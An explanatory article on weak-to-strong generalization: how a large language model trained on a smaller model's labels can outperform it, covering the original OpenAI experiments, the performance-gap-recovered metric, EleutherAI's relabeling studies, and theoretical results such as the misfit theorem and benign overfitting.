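# Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Training a Strong Model on Its Own Labels or a Probe's Labels

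## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, trained on a less capable model's answers, becomes more accurate than that model. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and measured it in language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following July, and most later research on the subject reuses their setup.

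Interest in the effect comes from a worry about supervision. Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In an example from Burns and colleagues, an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code, and no human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls people in that position "weak supervisors".

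Researchers cannot easily study superhuman systems that do not yet exist, so the OpenAI team used a small model to stand in for human supervisors and a large model, trained on the small model's labels, to stand in for the superhuman system. The tasks have known answers, which the experimenters withhold from the large model during training and later use to grade it. The large model learned a great deal in pretraining, and the hope is that the labels need only draw out an ability it already has, in which case flawed labels might be good enough.

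### The three models

The procedure starts with two pretrained language models of different sizes. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Finetuning is a much shorter second phase of training on examples of one task.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each of which pairs the question with one candidate answer, and the model has to judge whether that answer is correct. The team kept the two classes roughly equal in size, so guessing scores 50%. They then split each dataset in half, keeping items that share a question in the same half, and trained three models:

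1. The **weak supervisor** is the small model, finetuned on the first half with true labels. Its predictions on the second half are the weak labels.
2. The **strong student** is the large model, finetuned on those weak labels.
3. The **strong ceiling** is another copy of the large model, finetuned on true labels. It serves as an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training data.

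The weak labels in these language tasks are probabilities. If the supervisor puts 0.7 on "yes", the student trains toward 0.7, and this is called a soft label. Rounding it to 1 gives a hardened label, which throws away the supervisor's doubt. The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For a soft label y and a student prediction f it equals

−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f),

and it is smallest when f equals y. Taken at face value, then, the training objective asks the student to copy the supervisor, mistakes included.

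Training ran for two passes over the data, with early stopping at the point where the model scored best on a separate validation set. The weak supervisor labeled the validation set too, because the experiment imitates a situation in which nobody has true labels, and using them to pick the stopping point would be cheating.

The rest of the text uses "plain weak-to-strong training" for this procedure, in which the student trains on the weak labels with none replaced or filtered out. It is still the common reference point. For instance, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) opens its technical part with the same three steps and score.

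### Performance gap recovered

That score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the strong student 72% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student beats its supervisor by 12 points out of a possible 30, so its PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. A PGR of 1 would mean that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on true ones.

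A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, because it would give the supervisor's answer to every test item, right or wrong, and get the same 60%. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. The perfect imitator has learned a rule that carries over to new items, which is to answer as the supervisor would. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should produce this result. A positive PGR therefore requires the student to fit its training objective imperfectly, and to depart from the supervisor's answers in ways that make it more accurate.

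PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, so when that gap is narrow, small changes in student accuracy cause large changes in PGR. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a one-point change in student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. PGR can fall below 0 if the student does worse than its supervisor, or rise above 1 if it exceeds the ceiling.

PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy, but a large pretrained model may be well above that accuracy before any finetuning, so PGR can be high even when training on the weak labels adds little. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the weak supervisor, a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model used without finetuning, averaged 43.1% on five sets of science and commonsense questions. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 73.8%, also without finetuning. Training it on a random sample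 of the weak labels raised its score to 74.7%, while training it on true labels instead raised it to 81.2%. Plain training on the weak labels therefore gives a PGR of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the same model before finetuning.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a different score, recovery, which measures improvement over the untrained student. On that scale the same run recovers 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points, or 12%. Recovery is typically higher in their results. When a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model labeled data for a 14-billion-parameter one, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.0%, against 87.0% with true labels, a recovery of 87%. The two scores measure different things, and a high PGR alone does not show that the weak labels contributed much.

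### What plain training achieved

Burns and colleagues tried plain training in three settings, with models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

The best results came on 22 standard language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. Even with very weak supervisors, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and PGR rose with the size of both supervisor and student. It was often above 50% for the largest students, which is why the usual summary is that plain training recovers about half the gap. When the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, the median PGR was only about 25%.

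Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The model reads the moves that led to a position and must produce the best next move, so a weak label is a move rather than a probability. When supervisor and student were close in size, PGR could exceed 40%. With the smallest supervisors it was near zero, and for a given supervisor it fell as the student got larger, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors scored below the same model without finetuning.

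In the last setting, reward modeling, the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. RLHF depends on such predictions, so this setting is the closest of the three to the problem that motivated the work. Students did worst here, usually recovering roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The team concluded that RLHF in its existing form would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

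Even these figures may overstate how well the method works, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues raise. First, a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas the students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the errors of small language models. Future models may therefore be more likely to imitate their supervisors than the students tested in 2023 were. Second, the pretraining text already contained examples of people solving many of these tasks, so the relevant ability may have been unusually easy to draw out.

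They have a partial answer to the second concern, from image recognition. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled pictures for students built on DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without any labels. AlexNet itself got 56.6% right. The smaller gain went to a student that reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, the larger to one that reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. So the effect does not require that the student has met the labels before. (The PGRs are 0.58 and 0.42. The more accurate student has the lower score, because its ceiling is so much higher.)

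Preference data remained difficult for methods that people tuned by hand. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that two of its authors worked on four earlier methods, including plain training, for seven days and reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on chat preferences. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. A team of AI agents then looked for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that the agents' best method transferred well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), and that it brought no statistically significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. Several of the high-scoring methods took part of their training signal from the strong model's own predictions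 or internal state.

### Which labels should the student train on?

Weak labels indicate which task the student should perform and supply an answer for each training item. The supervisor's errors enter through these answers, which the strong model might well get right more often than its supervisor. The rest of this text is about whether replacing some or all of the weak labels with labels from the strong model would make the student more accurate.

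The simplest choice is to train on the weak labels unchanged. A developer could instead relabel the training set with the predictions of a student already trained for one round, or with the output of a probe on the strong model's internal activations. Weak labels can also be mixed with the model's own, either in fixed proportions or item by item, or training can use no weak labels at all. Relying less on weak labels removes some of the supervisor's errors, but also some of the outside evidence about what the task is.

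A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the long vectors of numbers that its layers compute as it processes an input. To build one, a researcher runs every training item through the model without changing the model's weights, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits the classifier to predict the labels from them. The classifier is often logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it to a probability. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what the separate layers of a network do. The DINO students above were linear probes, since the team fitted a linear classifier to AlexNet's labels without changing the DINO vision model underneath.

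Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of interpretability research, that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. Presence may be enough for relabeling, since the aim is an accurate label and not an account of the model's reasoning. But the probe has to be trained on labels, and if only the weak ones are available, it can learn the supervisor's errors just as the student can.

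### The EleutherAI experiments

In 2024, EleutherAI's interpretability team compared several of these label sources under the same conditions, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong student. Both models are openly available, so anyone with modest hardware can repeat the work, unlike experiments on GPT-4. However, the experiments cover only one pair of models, at a scale far below the largest that OpenAI tested.

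The team divided each dataset into four parts:

| Part of the data | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training set | True | Training the supervisor |
| Strong training set | Weak | Training the student |
| Validation set | Weak | Deciding when to stop training the student |
| Test set | True | Grading all models and probes |

The team trained all models for three passes over their data. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. As in the OpenAI experiments, they used only weak labels for the student's early stopping.

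Performance here means ROC AUC, not accuracy. Google's tutorial page *Classification* defines AUC as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC does not depend on the cutoff for classifying an answer as correct. A model that assigned 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.6 to every incorrect one would have an AUC of 1.0, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would classify every answer as correct and have only 50% accuracy on a balanced test set. EleutherAI calculates PGR from AUC, while the OpenAI team used accuracy on the same kind of task, so their PGR figures are not directly comparable.

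The experiments covered 25 datasets: the 22 from the OpenAI paper, one of which (the science questions of SciQ) appeared in two versions, and two additions. On four of the 25, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999. With no gap to recover, PGR on those four is mostly a ratio of noise to noise, so the team dropped them, leaving 21 informative datasets.

Unless stated otherwise, EleutherAI trained the student with the log-confidence loss at a weight of 0.5, so its target on each item was an even average of the weak label and its own hardened prediction. Comparing a relabeling method with this standard student therefore measures the effect of more self-labeling, not the effect of adding self-labeling to training on weak labels alone.

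## Why a strong model can do better than its labels

The student can only gain on its supervisor on items where it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the student's lead in accuracy equals the share of all items where it corrects the supervisor minus the share where it makes a new mistake.

Suppose the supervisor labels 60% of items correctly, and the student agrees with 90% of its correct labels and 60% of its wrong ones. The student then corrects the supervisor's errors on 16% of all items and makes new errors on 6%, so it scores 70%.

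Short training and finite data can explain why a student fits its labels imperfectly, but not why it departs from them mostly where the supervisor is wrong.

### Accuracy peaks and then falls

Burns and colleagues measured their students' accuracy on true labels during training. In reward modeling, where students saw the data only once, accuracy typically kept rising until the end of training if student and supervisor were close in size. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before training ended.

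During the first pass, the model sees each example only once, so it cannot be memorizing examples. It is learning regularities in the supervisor's errors, which the team calls overfitting to the weak labels.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by training past the best point, they used true labels, for diagnosis only, to stop training when accuracy was highest. In reward modeling, this ideal stopping point added about 5 points of PGR (one point is 0.01). On the language datasets, it added 15 points compared with the end of training, and 10 points compared with stopping where the student best matched held-out weak labels. Stopping by weak labels, which a developer could do in practice, therefore captured only about a third of the available gain. These figures may be slightly too high, because noise tends to inflate the highest of many measurements.

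The pattern also appears outside OpenAI's models. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found significant overfitting to wrong labels on mathematical benchmarks. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, derived a similar sequence for small convolutional networks with plentiful data, in which the student corrects labels early in training and overtraining can then undo some of the benefit.

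Burns and colleagues tried several standard ways of making the labels harder to fit, including stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA, and saw no significant improvement. They also added random noise to the weak labels. The students then reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate. Fitting the labels less closely helps only if the student departs from them where they are wrong.

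### Which mistakes the student copies

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer, measures imitation directly. If a student agreed with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, agreement could never exceed the supervisor's accuracy. In the example above agreement is 78% and the supervisor's accuracy 60%, so the two must share mistakes on at least 18% of items. (They actually share mistakes on 24%.)

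Burns and colleagues found that students given plain training agreed with their supervisors at consistently high rates, often noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at every model size. Even students that beat their supervisors copied many of the supervisors' errors.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's labels. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, the training objective rewards imitation, and the comparison did not rely on early stopping. The trend was strongest on items the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when the team measured cross-entropy instead of matching answers. The team describes this as inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse at a task, in this case imitation. Researchers had seen a related effect in knowledge distillation, where a model trained to reproduce another's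 predictions often fails to match them despite having ample capacity.

A large student can lose accuracy late in training and still finish with fewer copied mistakes than a small one. So the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes is consistent with the finding that overfitting is worst when the gap between supervisor and student is large. The first is a comparison between students of different sizes, and the second is about changes during a single student's training.

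Lower agreement isn't always a good sign either. In chess, agreement also fell as the students got larger, but PGR fell too. A chess position has many bad moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and still play another bad one.

An appendix to the same paper tests the role of the errors more directly, by changing what kind of mistakes the labels contain while keeping the number of mistakes fixed. The simplest version uses the science questions of SciQ. The team recorded activations from a mid-sized GPT-4-family model and fitted logistic regressions to them. The supervisor saw only the first entries of each activation vector, while the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. They compared three kinds of label:

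- **Labels from the restricted supervisor.** The student barely improved on its supervisor, and agreement was well above the supervisor's accuracy.
- **True labels flipped at random, to the same accuracy.** These errors have no pattern to learn, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **Labels from a supervisor with 300 entries, plus random flips.** The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-entry supervisor. It averaged out the noise and kept the systematic errors.

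Finetuned language models behaved in much the same way. The team flipped some true labels to match a real weak supervisor's error rate. Each set of labels had its errors on a different group of items: the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely across these sets. When the errors were on the longest prompts, a pattern that is very easy to learn, students overfitted much faster than they did on a real supervisor's labels. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

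In the most extreme test, the team added a sentence to every prompt, giving the weak label as somebody's opinion and asking what the model thought. The student could then imitate its supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR under plain training fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The supervisor's accuracy and the student's pretraining were unchanged, so the drop came from making the supervisor's errors trivial to copy.

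A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good a student it will produce. Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that are linear in their labels.

### Salience

A student might fail to learn its supervisor's mistakes because they are hard to copy, but that doesn't explain why it learns the right answers instead. Burns and colleagues suggest that the right answers are already salient to the student. A model trained on a lot of scientific text probably represents internally whether an answer to a science question is correct. It is much less likely to represent which answers one particular small model would give. The weak labels fit both concepts fairly well, and the student learns the more salient one first during finetuning.

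If large models already know how to do these tasks, they should need very little training to perform them. On seven of the language tasks, the team compared finetuning on true labels with prompting, using either instructions alone or five correctly labeled examples. Prompting worked poorly at most model sizes. In the largest models, prompting with five examples became competitive with finetuning on many tasks, though five examples are far too few to teach a model science or ethics. When the five labels came from a weak supervisor, accuracy was lower than with true labels, but the largest students still matched or beat plain finetuning on weak labels. The tasks overlap with the pretraining text, which may inflate the prompting results in particular.

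If this account is right, making a concept more salient should also improve generalization. Burns and colleagues tested this in reward modeling, where plain training had done worst. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the dataset's conversations and candidate responses, without using people's preferences between the responses. This step, called generative finetuning, also raised the strong ceiling, so they compared the student with a ceiling that had received the same extra training. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the true peak, PGR reached 30 to 40%, comparable to the results on the other tasks.

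The text included the responses that people ranked worst, so it did not directly reveal their preferences. But some responses came from humans or stronger models, and a student could have learned something from them about what good answers look like. Part of the gain may therefore come from new information rather than greater salience.

Linear probes can also test for salience, since a concept that a linear probe can detect is one the model represents in an accessible form. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, a probe fitted to the original strong model with true labels reached 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. When the model was first finetuned on weak labels, a new probe fitted with true labels reached 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the finetuned model's own answers. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answers easier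 to read from the model's activations, even though its own answers still reproduced some of the errors in those labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated what the student already knew from what the supervisor taught it. They trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks and sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling got them right. On items that the ceiling got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The student could hardly have learned those answers from the supervisor, so this is good evidence that the weak labels draw out its existing ability.

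The student was also right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the strong model lacked. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model disagree on borderline items. Still, the result is strong enough to suggest that salience is only part of the explanation.

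Students also gained more on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The student reverted to its initial leanings more often on new items than on training items. However, all these numbers come from students trained with the log-confidence loss, not on the weak labels alone.

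The account's weak point is that salience has no agreed definition, and Burns and colleagues list finding one as an open problem. Without an independent measure, we can end up calling a concept salient simply because the student learned it. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the idea precise in a two-layer network, where weak supervision brings out features that pretraining had already roughly located.

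### The Bayesian reading

EleutherAI describes the same idea in terms of probability. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. For two hypotheses,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Many regularization methods, which discourage a model from adopting irregular solutions, have an interpretation as priors of this kind. In EleutherAI's reading, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, because the heuristics produced them. The pretrained student generalizes well because its prior favors the truth.

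A small example shows how the two forces interact. Let a supervisor be wrong on 20% of items, and let the student consider two hypotheses about the labels:

- **Truth:** each label is the correct answer, except for unpredictable errors 20% of the time.
- **Supervisor's rule:** each label is whatever the supervisor's rule gives, mistakes included.

The supervisor's rule predicts every label with probability 1. The truth gives probability 0.8 to each correct label and 0.2 to each wrong one. Ten typical labels, eight correct and two wrong, therefore have probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 under the truth. Each batch of ten multiplies the odds in favor of the supervisor's rule by about 149. If the student starts out a million to one in favor of the truth, the odds develop as follows:

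| Weak labels seen | Odds of truth to supervisor's rule | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 6,711 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 20 | 45 to 1 | 97.8% |
| 30 | 0.30 to 1 | 23.2% |
| 40 | 0.002 to 1 | 0.2% |

At first, the student's best guess is the correct answer to every question. After about 28 labels, its best guess becomes the supervisor's answer, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 80%. A prior of a trillion to one would only delay this switch to about 55 labels, because the prior is fixed while the evidence against it multiplies with each label.

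This accounts for the fall in accuracy during training. Accuracy rises at first because the labels rule out other tasks. For example, if a rule for an unrelated task matches only five of the ten labels, with the same 20% allowance for errors, those labels make it 64 times less likely relative to the truth. The student can therefore settle on the right task quickly and answer well for a while, then drift toward the supervisor's rule as labels accumulate.

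The good period lasts longer when the student is worse at modeling its supervisor. The switch would come after about 180 labels if the student's best model of the supervisor predicted 85% of the labels instead of all of them, and it would never come if that model predicted only 80%, which is no better than predicting the true answers.

The experiments with simulated errors fit this pattern. No general rule predicts random flips, so the truth remains more probable than the alternatives. A rule about prompt length is simple enough to have a fairly high prior, and it predicts the length-based errors exactly, so it becomes more probable than the truth early on. Copying an opinion from the prompt is an even simpler rule.

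The example is idealized, since gradient descent is not Bayesian updating and the million-to-one prior is invented. Real students train on thousands of labels without becoming copies of their supervisors, which suggests that each label is much weaker evidence for the supervisor's rule than it is in the example. The Bayesian reading also can explain why larger students copy fewer mistakes only if pretraining on a larger scale strengthens a model's prior for the truth more than it improves the model's ability to predict its supervisor.

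EleutherAI's student models beat their supervisors on all 21 informative datasets. A prior for the truth would produce this result, but other explanations could also account for it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives some formal support to the explanation based on a prior by proving that, in a simple regression model, a student can outperform its teacher if the student's regularization suits the target better.

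### Should a good learner simply learn its teacher?

A Bayesian learner normally does best when one of its hypotheses describes the data accurately. Here the data are the weak model's labels, so an accurate hypothesis is a model of the weak model. If the strong model is more capable in every respect, it should be able to represent everything the weak model does, and with enough labels it should learn to copy the weak model.

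A 2025 LessWrong post titled *Weak to strong generalization* argues that this objection does not always hold. Suppose 90% of a teacher's outputs follow the intended behavior and 10% follow an unwanted one. To imitate the teacher, a student needs a hypothesis that mixes the two behaviors in those proportions, but it may have only a separate hypothesis for each. Of those two, the intended behavior fits the data better. The student must tolerate some mismatch for this to work, because otherwise the first unwanted output would rule out the intended behavior. The post compares this to emulators for old game consoles, which need much more powerful hardware than the consoles had. A student only somewhat stronger than its teacher may likewise be unable to imitate it exactly. In a comment below the post, its author concedes that the post's theoretical model probably understates the role of gradient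 descent.

The post also describes its author's confusion about why the student does not reproduce its supervisor's error rate. Weak labels are like a textbook full of typos. A reader who cannot predict individual typos may still learn how common they are, and could go on to write with typos at the same rate. Part of the explanation is how researchers grade students. A student that puts 0.9 on the right answer and 0.1 on the wrong one has learned the error rate, but researchers count only its more probable answer, which is always correct. If the student sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would be wrong a tenth of the time.

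None of this stops a much stronger student with unlimited labels from eventually learning its teacher's errors, as the student in the worked example does after 30 labels. The LessWrong post accepts this limit.

A student can get worse as it gets better at modeling its teacher. When only the student's own biases correct the teacher's systematic mistakes, predicting those mistakes better makes them easier to copy. A still more capable student might improve again if it learned to distinguish what the teacher would say from what the teacher would want it to say, but plain training doesn't reward it for acting on that difference. The students of 2023 showed no sign of this decline, since larger ones copied fewer mistakes, but future models may.

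To avoid imitation in the limit, the LessWrong post proposes treating weak labels as weaker evidence. The amount each label shifts the odds would shrink fast enough to keep the total effect bounded. If the labels in the worked example could never shift the odds by more than a factor of 1,000 in total, the truth would remain at least 1,000 to 1 ahead however many labels arrived. Discounting every label by the same fraction would only delay the switch to imitation. The drawback of the bound is that it also limits how far the labels can correct a student whose prior favors the wrong answer.

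The alternative is to give the strong model's prior more weight. If that prior is why the model outperforms its supervisor, relying on it more should improve the model further. EleutherAI designed its relabeling experiments on this reasoning, to "lean harder on the strong model's inductive biases" while still using all the training data. Training a model on its own predictions pulls it specifically toward its prior about the task, unlike weight decay, dropout and LoRA, which had failed to help OpenAI's student models.

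## What the theorems say about the strong model's inductive bias

The argument for relying on the strong model's inductive bias assumes that this bias favors the truth. Several groups have built mathematical models in which a student provably improves on its supervisor, and their proofs require an exact statement of the bias. Some groups place the bias in the set of functions the student can express, some in how strongly the student's features respond to the truth, and some in the pretrained weights. These choices lead to different predictions, including about whether more weak labels help or hurt.

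### The misfit theorem

The best-known result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student has a fixed representation, which turns each input into a vector of features, and training only chooses a function of those features. The labels are real numbers and the loss is squared error. The theorem makes three assumptions:

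- **Exact training.** The student finds the available function with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor's labels.
- **Convexity.** Any weighted average of two available functions is also available. Linear functions have this property.
- **Realizability.** The true function is one of the available functions.

The misfit is the average squared difference that remains between student and supervisor after training. The theorem is

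student error ≤ weak error − misfit,

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. If the weak error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the functions' outputs. The functions available to the student form a convex region that contains the truth, T, and the trained student, S, is the point in that region nearest to the supervisor, W.

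In the simplest case, the region is flat like a tabletop, and W is above it. S is the point on the table directly below W, and T is somewhere else on the table. The line from S to W is vertical and the line from S to T is horizontal, so the triangle has a right angle at S. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from W to T (0.30) is the sum of the squared distances from W to S (0.12) and from S to T (0.18).

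If the region has an edge and S lies on it, the angle at S can be wider than a right angle, but never narrower. To see why, move a fraction t of the way from S toward T:

‖S + t(T − S) − W‖² = ‖S − W‖² + 2t⟨T − S, S − W⟩ + t²‖T − S‖²

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the average product of two functions. The region is convex, so the new point lies inside it and can't be closer to W than S is. The last two terms must therefore add up to at least zero. Dividing their sum by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ⟨T − S, S − W⟩ ≥ 0. Setting t = 1 in the same equation then gives ‖T − W‖² ≥ ‖S − W‖² + ‖T − S‖², which is the theorem.

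The strong model's inductive bias enters the theorem through realizability, the assumption that the student's set of functions includes the truth. The theorem puts no condition on the supervisor. The student improves on the supervisor because its set includes the truth and excludes part of the supervisor's error. Li and Cai show that, for students that project the labels onto a linear set of functions, the gain exactly equals the part of the supervisor's squared error that lies outside the student's set, minus the error the student would have even with unlimited true labels. In the example above, 0.12 of the supervisor's error lies outside the set and is removed, and the student copies the other 0.18. If the student had an error of 0.15 even with unlimited true labels, it would end at 0.33, worse than the supervisor's 0.30.

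In one of Li and Cai's constructions, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on where their errors lie. And if the student can express the supervisor's function exactly, the misfit is zero and the student is a copy. (For the same reason, the theorem promises no gain from a second round in which the student trains on its own predictions.)

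### Is misfit good news?

A developer can measure misfit without any true labels, but misfit indicates a gain only if the student's functions come close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles in their simulations, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The misfit then matched the amount by which the student was worse than its supervisor. They got the same result with the original roles when they pretrained both networks on 5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000. With so little data, the larger network learned the worse representation.

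Unlabeled data cannot show which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students. In both, the student discards the same component of the weak labels. In one world that component is part of the truth, and the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's. In the other it is part of the supervisor's error, and the student's squared error is 3 lower.

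Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite data and for students that can only approximate the truth. If the best function available to the student has squared error ε, and the student trains on n labels, the bound loosens by terms proportional to √ε and n^(−1/4). These terms are large. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, nearly as large as the misfit in the example, and halving the sampling term takes 16 times as many labels.

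In their simulations, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. They then trained linear heads on MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules, using labels from eight much smaller transformers. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the supervisor with the lowest weak error minus misfit produced the best student, but that value was 0.90 and the student's actual error was 1.07. All eight students' errors exceeded this ideal bound, by between 0.04 and 0.17. Weak error minus misfit was useful for ranking the supervisors, though calculating it requires some true labels to measure the weak error.

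### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions and cross-entropy, which the original theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the theorem to a family of losses, with a similar inequality, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. For classification, misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

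The extension doesn't apply to the usual cross-entropy loss, because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments and the theorem needs the student's prediction in the place where standard training puts the weak label. Logistic regression also violates the convexity assumption, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by letting the student average k logistic heads, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that doesn't require convexity.

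To test their version, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used the smallest GPT-2 model to label four text datasets for three larger GPT-2 models, and trained 100 heads on each larger model. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, which fits the theory. But the gains were consistently smaller than the misfit, although the theorem says they should be at least as large.

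The likely reason is that realizability fails, since the students still had a substantial loss when trained on true labels. When the researchers replaced the true answers in the test with the best strong model's predictions, gain and misfit agreed much better. But the gain then measures progress toward what the strong model can learn, which may differ from the truth. The theorem also concerns loss, and a student can lower its loss without getting more answers right.

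### Fitting every weak label and still generalizing

The misfit theorem gives no useful guarantee when the student can reproduce its supervisor perfectly, and a language model with billions of adjustable weights can fit a few thousand labels of almost any kind. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyzes a student that fits every weak label, right or wrong, and can still approach perfect accuracy on new items, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

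The student is a linear classifier with far more features than training examples. Many weight vectors fit all the labels, and the training rule picks the shortest. Gradient descent started from zero tends toward the same solution. The features are Gaussian, and a small group, called the favored features, varies much more than the rest. The true label is the sign of one favored feature.

The shortest solution uses favored features for any pattern in the labels that they can capture, because a small weight on a favored feature changes the output a lot. It fits what is left over, including the supervisor's errors, by spreading tiny weights across a huge number of other features. These tiny weights produce exactly the required corrections on the training items but produce noise on a new item, and that noise can be small compared with the contribution of the true feature.

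Wu and Sahai call the contribution of the true feature its survival and the size of everything else contamination. Accuracy depends only on their ratio:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(survival / contamination) / π

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

The supervisor is a classifier of the same kind, trained on true labels but with features that favor the truth less. The following case satisfies the theorem's conditions when the supervisor has 1,000 true labels:

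| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | about 16,000 | about 8 million |
| Favored features | about 16 | about 250 |
| Variance of a favored feature, relative to the others | 2 times | 63 times |

The theorem describes what happens as all these quantities grow together at fixed rates. In this case the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, so its labels are almost random. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has more weak labels than a threshold, which here is on the order of 16,000, and 50% if it has fewer. Its accuracy would also approach 50% if it trained on the supervisor's 1,000 true labels, so here the student learns more from a large number of very poor labels than from a small number of perfect ones.

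The threshold falls when the student's features favor the truth more strongly, and rises when the supervisor's features favor it less. If both models have the same features, the student cannot succeed where its supervisor fails. The whole effect therefore depends on the truth standing out more in the student's representation than in the supervisor's.

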